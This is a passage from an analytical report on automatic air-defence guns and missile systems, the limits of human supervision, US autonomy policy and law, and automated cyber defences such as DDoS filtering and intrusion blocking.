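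| Tornado, 2003 | Accounts conflict | The crew, according to the British inquiry | The aircraft, labelled an anti-radiation missile |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, according to Scharre | The computer, after an order to ready the launchers | A false track or the aircraft, labelled a ballistic missile |

Tighter criteria would probably have saved the Tornado and might have kept Jarrett's gun from firing at chaff. They are easy to apply, since somebody only has to change the settings before the ship or battery goes to war. But tightening them also lets some real weapons through. The British board could recommend tighter criteria confidently because it knew afterwards what Iraq had and had not fired.

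Better identification helps only when the friendly object is an aircraft that can reply. Chaff and wrecked drones have no identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Even for aircraft, IFF remains unreliable two decades after the Patriot accidents. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators found out-of-date IFF information on the cruiser's screens, missing displays and replies that did not match the shared radar picture. People decided to fire in that case, but an automatic rule using the same data would have had the same problem.

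Neither remedy protects a ship behind the target. An exercise planner can keep other ships out of the line of fire, and El Paso's crew could have done so because nobody was attacking them. In battle, escorts stay close to the ship they protect, so moving them out of the line of fire may weaken the defence.

Mode confusion calls for changes to the controls and procedures. A console could warn that readying the launchers will cause an immediate launch, or it could return the battery to semi-automatic mode whenever the launchers go into standby. The second option is safer for friendly aircraft, but a crew that expects automatic fire may then wait for a launch that never comes. A ship's crew can make a similar mistake when its gun is in standby.

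### How often does it happen?

The figures for Patriot in 2003 allow a rough estimate of its error rate. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and around 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had observed every flight once, the system would have had about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Its two fatal errors would then be a rate of less than one in a million. Real batteries saw only some of the flights, but they may have classified the same aircraft several times, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

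Even such high reliability was not good enough. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 25 million for us to expect one such accident in every ten wars of that size, rather than two in a single war. Nobody can demonstrate that rate on a test range, because the tests would need tens of millions of realistic observations.

The record looks much worse when measured against the number of times Patriot crews or computers fired. The panel credited Patriot with engaging all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas and destroying at least eight. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 engagements, of which 18% were wrongful. Both this figure and the earlier one are correct, but the earlier one matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly near a battery, while the 18% matters to a soldier looking at a track that the computer has just labelled a missile.

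Neither figure measures the danger of automatic mode itself, because the crew seems to have approved the shot at the Tornado. Comparing the modes would require the number of hours and tracks in each, which the Army has not published.

The Phalanx's accident rate cannot be calculated, because there are no public figures for its hours in automatic mode or the number of harmless tracks it has encountered. Bode and Watts report that at least 89 militaries use some kind of air defence system, but not how much they use it. Two known accidents in about two years might reflect a serious fault, or they might be rare exceptions in a very large number of safe hours.

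Even the number of accidents is uncertain. Three of the Navy's own histories omit the Jarrett burst, even though it left marks on one of the most famous ships in the world, so a burst that hit only the sea could easily have left no public trace.

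## Can a supervisor stop a wrong engagement in time?

To stop a wrong engagement, a supervisor has to notice it, judge that it is wrong and press the right control. He may well manage this before the gun fires at a friendly aircraft if his console warns him early and he is paying attention. Once the gun has opened fire, he is probably too late.

### The arithmetic of a veto

A veto is useful only if:

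time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time before the harm

General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems lists two rates of fire for the Phalanx, the higher being 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. At that rate, if the supervisor first notices the problem when the gun fires and takes two seconds to stop it, the gun may have fired 150 rounds by then.

That assumes a burst of at least two seconds. If the crew has set the gun to fire 100 rounds at a time, the burst ends after 1.3 seconds and the supervisor's order can only prevent the next one. He also can't call back rounds already in the air, which take about two seconds to reach an aircraft 1.5 kilometres away.

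The supervisor has much more time to stop a wrong engagement if the console shows the target when the tracking radar locks on, because the target then has about 5.4 kilometres to fly before the gun opens fire.

| Approaching object | Speed | Time from lock-on to opening fire |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 60 m/s | 90 seconds |
| A-6 attack aircraft, as in the 1996 accident | 175 m/s | 31 seconds |
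| Slower missile | 300 m/s | 18 seconds |
| Faster missile | 680 m/s | 8 seconds |

If the supervisor needs 3 seconds to notice, 10 to judge and 2 to act, he could save anything slower than 360 metres a second in those 15 seconds. That speed is faster than sound and faster than most friendly aircraft fly near a ship. He therefore has more time to intervene than the gun's rate of fire suggests. He has the least time when a friendly aircraft flies as fast as a missile, which is also when he is most likely to mistake it for one.

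Other weapons may leave less time. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate properly in the about six seconds many close-in weapons take to respond. A supervisor who spends two seconds noticing and two acting would have two left to judge. But the supervisor may have longer if the target is still out of range when the weapon detects it.

Patriot crews have a further chance to stop a wrong engagement because they can abort a missile in flight. After a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not aborted the missile, because it judged that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls this judgement hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft, since their screens had shown a ballistic missile. If he is right, the abort control was of little use because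 the crew had no reason to press it.

### Why supervisors miss mistakes

After the 2003 accidents, Major General Michael Vane, a senior air defence commander, asked Army researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that it is unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for long periods in which nothing unusual happens.

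In the earlier illustration, a gun in automatic mode meets one harmless qualifying track a day and wrongly engages one in 20, so it makes a mistake every 20 days on average. If three sailors share the watch, each would have to intervene about once every two months and should leave the gun alone the rest of the time.

A supervisor can also lose situational awareness, the knowledge of what is around the ship, what it means and what it is likely to do next. A sailor who has followed an aircraft for ten minutes knows where it came from and whether its pilot has answered the radio, but one who looks up when an alarm sounds has to work this out while the gun prepares to fire. According to Hawley, people who have been out of the control loop are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to take the right action.

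Supervisors can have too little to do or too much. Bode and Watts report that having too little to do made crews inattentive, and that this was a key factor in the Patriot accidents. During a mass attack, the same crew could have far more tracks than they can follow. Adding work to keep them alert in quiet periods could therefore worsen the overload during an attack.

Automation bias is a separate problem that can affect even an alert person. It can cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The supervisor of an automatic gun can go along with a wrong decision simply by doing nothing.

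### What the experiments found

Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* reports an experiment in which 64 engineering students used a decision aid to retarget Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The students had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz on the symbols, which six others failed. One version of the aid, a printed sketch, showed data about the missiles. The other added icons marking suggested solutions.

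The experiment showed that more automation did not necessarily improve performance. Cummings and Guerlain also worried about automation bias, and the design for the missile's control system minimised automation of the retargeting decision. A paper exercise differs greatly from operating a warship, but this one tested the common assumption that a person with a computer's suggestion will do at least as well as a person without one.

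In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues studied people planning missile strikes with limited time. Under time pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often, although their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. If supervisors behave the same way, they will rely more on the computer when they have less time to check it.

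*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. Each person had five practice rounds and ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

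People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% among those with the most.

Respondents had good reason to take advice, so this switching was not necessarily all bias. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

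Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

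The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, against the civilians' 52%. The gap in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference, so training may have helped in some other way. But the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the civilians, and the experiment could not isolate the effect of their training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is hard to trust because it seems to include rounds in which the computer agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not rejecting advice. With AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each would have received it about 524 times in total, close to the 516 cases the researchers count.

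Other research suggests that automation bias depends heavily on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, for tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker bias or none.

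That is encouraging for trained crews, but experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

A more serious limitation is that these experiments mostly test people weighing advice rather than supervising a machine that will act without them. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents had to answer in every round, so they could not stop paying attention. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission. The results are therefore better evidence about manual mode than about automatic mode.

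### Is the supervisor's job impossible?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have left air defence operators with a role that is minimal but impossibly complex. The computer does most of the work, and their main remaining duty is to catch its mistakes. To do that, they have to understand how it selects targets, know what else is in the sky and be able to question its output. Yet automation has taken away much of the practice and time they would need.

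They conclude that an operator's control over a particular engagement is often meaningless, even if he formally has the final decision. They also argue that states have come to treat this arrangement as normal, and that operators at the bottom of the chain of command take the blame for faults in its design.

One case Bode and Watts discuss is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 missile system shot down near Tehran on 8 January 2020. The crew had been told that cruise missiles were coming, could not reach their superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. It is unclear which mode the system was in, but Bode and Watts lean towards manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer should not have confused them.

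If so, the case shows how little a person can do in ten seconds, but it is not a failure of supervision, because the operator had to act for the missile to launch. All the cases that Bode and Watts examine in detail are disasters, so they can show how human control fails but not how often it works.

Paul Scharre and others reply that the meaningful judgement comes earlier, when people set the criteria and decide to enable automatic fire. On this view, a captain who enables it knowing what the gun will shoot at, and what is likely to fly near his ship in the next ten minutes, has made a real decision about the use of force and does not have to make it again for each missile. Bode and Watts accept that commanders can limit what a weapon attacks, where and when, but argue that these limits can fail and do not make up for an operator who cannot judge the engagement in front of him.

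Patriot's history helps show when Scharre's argument works. According to Hawley, the logic for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to engage, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks this was entirely appropriate for its mission. Few friendly objects would have been at that altitude, and the risk of a wrongful engagement was small compared with the risk of a nuclear strike.

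Patriot used similar logic at much lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Whoever enables automatic fire there is making a decision about many more objects that they cannot foresee. Hawley particularly objects that automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence an engagement under way.

### Patriot and Aegis: similar machines, different habits

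*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems have similar modes, but the services gave their crews very different ideas of what they were supposed to do.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |
| Guidance on its use | Automatic was the default in 2002 | Training and doctrine favour human decisions |
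| Identifying tracks | Crews tended to trust the computer's label | Several qualified sailors take part, even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills; react quickly and trust the system | Warnings that equipment may fail; continual training |
| Best-known failure | Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 | Airliner shot down in 1988 despite correct computer data |

The Army's default is a problem for Scharre's argument. If judgement lies in the decision to enable automatic fire, a crew that enables it because the manual makes it the normal setting may have exercised little judgement. Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. After the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army relied on that mode more, while using less experienced crews and training them less.

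This history also counts against the strongest version of Bode and Watts's argument, because some of the supervisor's difficulty came from the Army's avoidable decision to cut training. But Hawley is less hopeful, and is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising such a system.

The comparison is too weak to show that the Navy's approach is safer. Ballistic missiles, one of Patriot's main targets, leave less time for human decisions than most aircraft do. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is poor evidence of how that crew had learned to think. Under the manual, sailors also had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply, which would not have protected a friendly pilot with broken equipment.

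The Navy's preference for human decisions has not prevented automation bias either. The Gettysburg's crew showed this a month after the comparison appeared, when they relied heavily on the ship's technology.

Scharre's argument is more convincing for a ship's gun that a captain enables for a few minutes against low-flying missiles. The captain can roughly predict what will meet the criteria, and a supervisor with 15 or 30 seconds may catch some mistakes. Bode and Watts are more convincing about a Patriot battery left in automatic mode under busy airspace.

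### Measures with some evidence behind them

Clear mode displays are an obvious remedy for mode confusion. The F/A-18 accident is the best evidence for them, and it also shows how a well-meant safeguard can fail. Hawley reports that the practice of keeping launchers in standby began after the Tornado accident ten days earlier, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. But the practice meant that an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire. A display therefore has to show what will happen next as well as which mode the system is in.

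Extra alarms are less promising. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, its pilots received so many alerts that they struggled to recognise what was happening, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. They also describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. An operator whose gun console sounds the same alarm for every track is likely to learn to ignore it.

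Drills help only if they include cases in which the computer is wrong. Hawley recommends "tough cases" that make crews think, because people who have learned a fixed procedure tend to fail in the same unusual situations as the software. After 2003 the Army added scenarios resembling the accidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels. Crews still made similar mistakes in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. This suggests that they had learned to recognise the old accidents better than new ones.

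It may also help to tell operators how reliable a particular output is. In the West Point experiment, cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The descriptions were part of the experiment and the advice was equally good in both cases, so the cadets were responding to what they had been told about its quality. A real console would need accurate reliability figures, because inflated ones would make operators more confident in its mistakes.

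Requiring permission from a higher headquarters can prevent wrongful engagements, but it can also leave a crew too little time to stop a real attack. After the F/A-18 accident, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that war, and fortunately there were no more ballistic missiles for it to engage. Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission.

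Short bursts limit the damage when a veto comes too late. With bursts of 60 rounds instead of 100, a wrong burst sends 40 fewer rounds towards a friendly aircraft, and the supervisor gets an earlier chance to prevent the next one. However, pausing between bursts could delay the defence against a real missile.

The arithmetic most clearly favours limits on when and where a gun can fire automatically, though there is no experimental proof that they work. On the earlier figures, a gun left in automatic mode all day makes a mistake every 20 days. If the captain enables automatic fire for only half an hour a day, the interval rises to 960 days. If he can also restrict it to a quarter of the compass, and harmless tracks come evenly from all directions, the interval rises to more than ten years. A supervisor is also much more likely to stay alert for half an hour than for a whole watch. But if a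 missile arrives at another time or from another direction, the gun will not fire until someone approves the shot.

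## What do law and military policy require?

Neither the law of armed conflict nor published Pentagon policy requires a person to approve each shot from a ship's gun. Both impose duties on the people who decide when the gun may fire by itself, and on anyone who can stop it. A ship's rules of engagement can be stricter, but navies usually keep them secret.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

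The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

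The requirement for human judgment can be met without a person approving every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who takes it to mean human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. In her example, a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon, which then operates by itself. On this reading, a captain who checks the local air traffic and enables a Phalanx for half an hour has exercised judgment over everything it fires at in that time. This reading is close to Paul Scharre's view of where the meaningful judgment lies.

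The word "appropriate" lets the standard vary with the time available but makes it hard to enforce. If a captain left the gun on automatic for a month, his superiors would find no test in the directive of whether he had used too little judgment.

It also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. The weapon's controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Patriot's controls seem to have fallen short of that requirement in 2003, if Scharre is right that an officer readied the launchers without realising that they would fire. The services must also make sure that crews understand a weapon's limitations under realistic conditions, which Hawley found missing from Patriot training.

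In the directive's glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than avoiding all risk by never firing. Unintended engagements include any use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, such as friendly jets and airliners.

### The exemption that fits Phalanx

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Certain defensive weapons are exempt from this review if they meet several conditions. Phalanx meets all of them, although some fit it better than others.

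The weapon must be operator-supervised. Phalanx qualifies because its designers gave it a manual override, even though a sailor may not have time to use it.

The weapon must select and engage materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A missile is clearly equipment, but so is a crewed jet or an armed boat, even though the people aboard may die with it. The clause therefore seems to exclude a gun that picks out individual people, but not one that fires at vehicles with people inside.

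The purpose must be local defence, which the directive does not define. A gun with an effective range of 1.5 kilometres seems capable only of local defence, but the long-range missiles on an Aegis ship are harder to classify.

The weapon must be for intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks. A missile 12 seconds away plainly counts, but a lone drone nine minutes away may not. This condition affects commanders as well as designers, because commanders must not use a weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific approval. A captain who routinely used automatic mode against single slow drones would have a weaker claim to the exemption than one who used it against missiles.

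The last part of the clause requires the weapon to defend a staffed installation or a crewed platform. A Phalanx on a crewed warship meets this requirement, as does its land-based counterpart, C-RAM, at a staffed base.

The exemption removes only the senior review. The Pentagon still has to test the weapon, train its crews, review its legality and meet the human-judgment standard. Officials also have to document their finding that the exemption applies. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refuses to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't easily check which weapons officials treat as exempt.

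The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, as Basumallik and colleagues explain.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 reissue kept the human-judgment standard. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, with added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to support reviews. The most important changes for defensive weapons are to the details of the exemption, as a comparison with the Department of Defense's 2012 text shows.

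| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any except people | Materiel targets |
| Defence of a crewed ship | By a weapon on board | By a weapon on board or elsewhere in a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt if operator-supervised and used against materiel |
| Operator's controls | Must be easy for trained operators to understand | Must also show which actions the operator and the system will perform |
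| Legal review in an urgent case | The deputy secretary cannot waive it | No such sentence, but a separate duty to carry out legal reviews remains |

Including networked defence lets a weapon on one ship protect another without a senior review. It also makes the decision to fire depend more on shared data, and the Gettysburg accident showed how badly a crew can err when shared data and friend-or-foe equipment fail.

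The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is surprisingly broad because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, even though there is no crew to save. In the earlier illustration, automatic fire was worthwhile once more than 4% of the tracks that met the gun's criteria were hostile. If losing an uncrewed boat is a tenth as bad as a missile hit on a crewed ship, and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 29%. On that reasoning, the directive should be stricter about automatic fire in defence of uncrewed boats than of crewed ships.

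Both versions of the directive exclude cyberspace capabilities altogether. This is broader than the exemption for ship guns such as Phalanx, which removes only one layer of approval. Autonomous cyber tools are also exempt from the directive's requirements for human judgment, realistic testing and clear controls, though other laws and policies still apply to them. Even without the cyber exclusion, the directive probably wouldn't apply to most software that defends a network by cutting off an infected laptop, because it excludes any system that isn't a weapon.

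### An overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. However, the 2012 version already required the Pentagon to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years, so the main change is that reviews must happen more often.

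The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. A Phalanx in automatic mode arguably meets that condition already. The memorandum does not order any particular change to the human-judgment standard or the exemption.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. It must brief the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but the briefing need not be public. The 2023 text appears to be the latest available.

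The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg revealed the contents in June in a report carried by NDTV. The revision foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them, and it suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of armed conflict.

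When asked about the report, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Like Lord Astor's assurance to the British parliament, this is true of a Phalanx in automatic mode only if enabling that mode counts as the critical decision. The doctrine matters less for ship guns than for other weapons, because staff hardly need to select a target when a missile is already flying at the ship.

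Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the order for a quick update within a week. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published by Gallego's office (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. This is plausible, since Jarrett's gun fired at chaff by accident in 1991, and an enemy who knew a gun's criteria could try to produce a similar result on purpose.

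Hegseth has pressed for speed in defence against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The order also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons, which is sensible as long as they do weigh both. It left the rules on operational use unchanged. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that he told officials in a revised memo of 5 November to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Officials now have to account for refusing permission, which may make them more willing to grant it.

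### What the Senate's draft would add

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, approved in June, would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to Liang, the bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Systems would also have to record their target selection data and logic.

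None of this would require approval of each shot. For a gun that already has an override, the draft's provisions on records may matter more. They would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A thorough repository could begin to show how often automatic guns select the wrong target, especially if the services also recorded the guns' hours in automatic mode.

The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The House passed it 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate has not taken up its own bill since a procedural vote failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). By mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The Senate language could well return, because Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill it was largely based on, is in line to chair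 the committee.

### A commander's duties under the law of armed conflict

A captain who fires in defence must still follow the rules on attacks. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not ratified the protocol, and the protocol's detailed rules apply mainly to fighting that affects civilians on land. But customary law also gives warships at sea the basic duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm.

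A captain in a busy strait who expects a missile attack in the next half hour may direct fire only at military objectives, such as an incoming missile, and not at a passing airliner. He must also do what is feasible to verify his targets. With the weapon in automatic mode, he cannot do this for each track as it appears, so he has to do most of it beforehand by checking air routes and timetables, warning civilian aircraft away and making sure that the engagement criteria would exclude an airliner coming in to land.

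The captain then has to consider who else the gun might hit. Rounds that miss the missile could reach a ferry four kilometres away. The expected harm to its passengers must not be excessive compared with the military advantage of stopping the missile. Saving a warship and its crew is a very large advantage, but if the captain has time, he should still move his ship or block the gun from firing in the ferry's direction.

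The duty continues after he has enabled the mode. Anyone who can stop the attack must do so once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A supervisor who recognises an airliner therefore has a legal duty to press hold fire if he still can.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as "an attack" when a weapon fires by itself. If the attack is the whole half hour of automatic fire, the captain can make the required judgments once, at the start. But if each burst is a separate attack, nobody has made those judgments about its target. The first reading is easier to defend for a short period in a well-understood area. It is much less convincing if the gun stays on automatic for a week, because the traffic the captain assessed on the first day will have changed.

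The law gives friendly pilots less protection because these rules are mainly for civilians. Shooting down an allied jet by mistake does not normally breach them. Most of the aircraft in the accidents described earlier were military, so their crews depended instead on policy, rules of engagement and military discipline.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* places legal duties on people, not weapons, so a captain cannot pass his duties to the machine. But an honest mistake is rarely a war crime, and a terrible accident may leave nobody criminally liable. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

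### Positions on defensive weapons and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross counts ships' automatic air defences as autonomous weapons, but does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and on those that target people. For the rest, it wants binding limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces may use them, along with effective human supervision. A gun that fires only at missiles, for a short time and under a sailor's supervision, comes close to meeting these conditions. But the committee also suggests confining such weapons to places without civilians, and ships often need their guns in straits full of merchant vessels and beneath civilian air routes.

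The ban that Human Rights Watch wants would not cover guns such as Phalanx, but the group has also called for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the weapons that remain legal. A Phalanx crew with early warning and a working override might satisfy such a rule, but a crew that learns of a target only when the gun fires would not.

The United States accepts automatic defence as lawful and has resisted a binding treaty. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it argued that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians by making weapons more accurate. That is plausible for a system that identifies targets well, but much less so for a gun that cannot read a friendly aircraft's identification signal.

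On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

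The negotiators will have to decide whether their definition covers close-in guns, which navies have used for decades. If it does, countries that own these guns will probably insist on an exception for defence against missiles, which could be worded like the Pentagon's. The negotiators would then face the same difficult cases, including slow drones and crewed boats. The conference works by consensus, so a single government could block a text that restricted its ships too much.

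## How much of cyber defence already acts without approval?

Much of cyber defence has acted without approval for years. In April 2026, the American internet company Cloudflare dealt with 6.46 trillion hostile web requests, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks hit record scale as 1 Tbps+ campaigns become more common* (2026), far too many for people to approve each response. Other software automatically drops suspicious connections or disconnects infected laptops. Unlike a ship's gun, these defences usually stay in automatic mode all year. People still approve most of the bigger changes to working systems, but AI agents that could make such changes on their own are starting to appear.

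### Filtering floods of traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the attacker uses many computers, often hijacked household devices, to send a website more traffic than it can handle. Cloudflare's data centres stand between its customers' sites and the rest of the internet, so the flood reaches them first. As Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* explains, the filter relies on fingerprints and thresholds:

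1. The software gives incoming traffic a fingerprint, based on features that many of the requests share.
2. It measures how much traffic has that fingerprint.
3. If the amount passes a threshold, the software blocks the traffic, makes each visitor pass a test or simply records what happened, depending on the rule.

Cloudflare automatically protects all its customers against floods of malicious traffic. Customers can adjust the rules but don't approve each response. Cloudflare takes up to three seconds on average to detect and stop a flood aimed at the network itself. For floods of web requests, the average is up to 15 seconds, according to a 2024 version of Cloudflare's page.

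A person could rarely approve the response to a network flood in time. In the first half of 2026, 90.6% of the network floods that Cloudflare stopped ended in under ten minutes, and many lasted less than one. A flood of 31.4 terabits per second, the largest Cloudflare had disclosed at the time, lasted 35 seconds, according to IT Masters Mag's *Ataques DDoS de +1 Tbps se multiplicaron por seis*. An analyst who took a minute to approve the response would have been too late.

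There are also too many attacks for people to approve each response. Cloudflare (2026) counted more than 8,200 an hour between July and September. If an analyst needed two minutes for each, the company would need about 273 analysts working at all times. People are more useful in the rare long attacks, when they have time to adjust the rules. The share of network floods lasting more than three hours rose from 0.39% to 0.83% between the first and second quarters of 2026.

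If the filter turns away real customers, the site's owner can make the rule less sensitive, or set it to record only while looking for a better setting. This prevents further mistakes, but visitors who have already given up may not come back. Testing visitors does less damage than blocking them because real people can usually pass. It is hard to judge how often the filter is wrong because Cloudflare's headline figures cover the attacks it stopped but not the customers it turned away.

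### Blocking suspected intrusions

An intrusion prevention system checks network traffic for signs of a break-in and blocks the traffic that carries them. Snort, a free tool that Cisco maintains, can inspect a copy of the traffic and raise alerts, leaving a person to decide what to do. It can also be placed directly in the traffic's path, where it compares each packet (a small unit of data) with its rules and automatically discards any that match a rule marked "drop". This check delays every packet, so it has to finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

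According to Snort's documentation, an administrator has to turn on blocking. Snort then drops packets without human approval, and keeps dropping similar ones until someone changes the rule. It also has a test mode that records what it would have dropped but lets the traffic through. An administrator can run this mode for a week and check the record for legitimate traffic before turning on blocking.

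Fail2ban, another free tool, blocks internet addresses linked to suspicious activity. On its standard settings, it bans an address for ten minutes after five failed logins within ten minutes. The ban ends automatically, so someone who has forgotten her password can try again after ten minutes even if no administrator notices. But a whole office can share one address, in which case the ban also blocks her colleagues.

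An attacker can also avoid a ban by staying under the limit. With four guesses from each of 5,000 addresses, he can try 20,000 passwords every ten minutes. Lowering the limit to two failures would cut that to 5,000, but would also lock out many more people who had mistyped their passwords.

### Isolating devices and accounts

Once an attacker is inside a network, defenders try to contain him by cutting off the devices, accounts or connections he is using before he reaches others. An analyst can do this by hand, but some products do it automatically.

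Microsoft's documentation for its Defender security software describes a feature called automatic attack disruption. The software combines alerts from laptops, email and user accounts into a single incident. If it detects an attack with enough confidence, it identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls. It then disables the accounts and contains the devices, so that other computers running Defender block communication with them.

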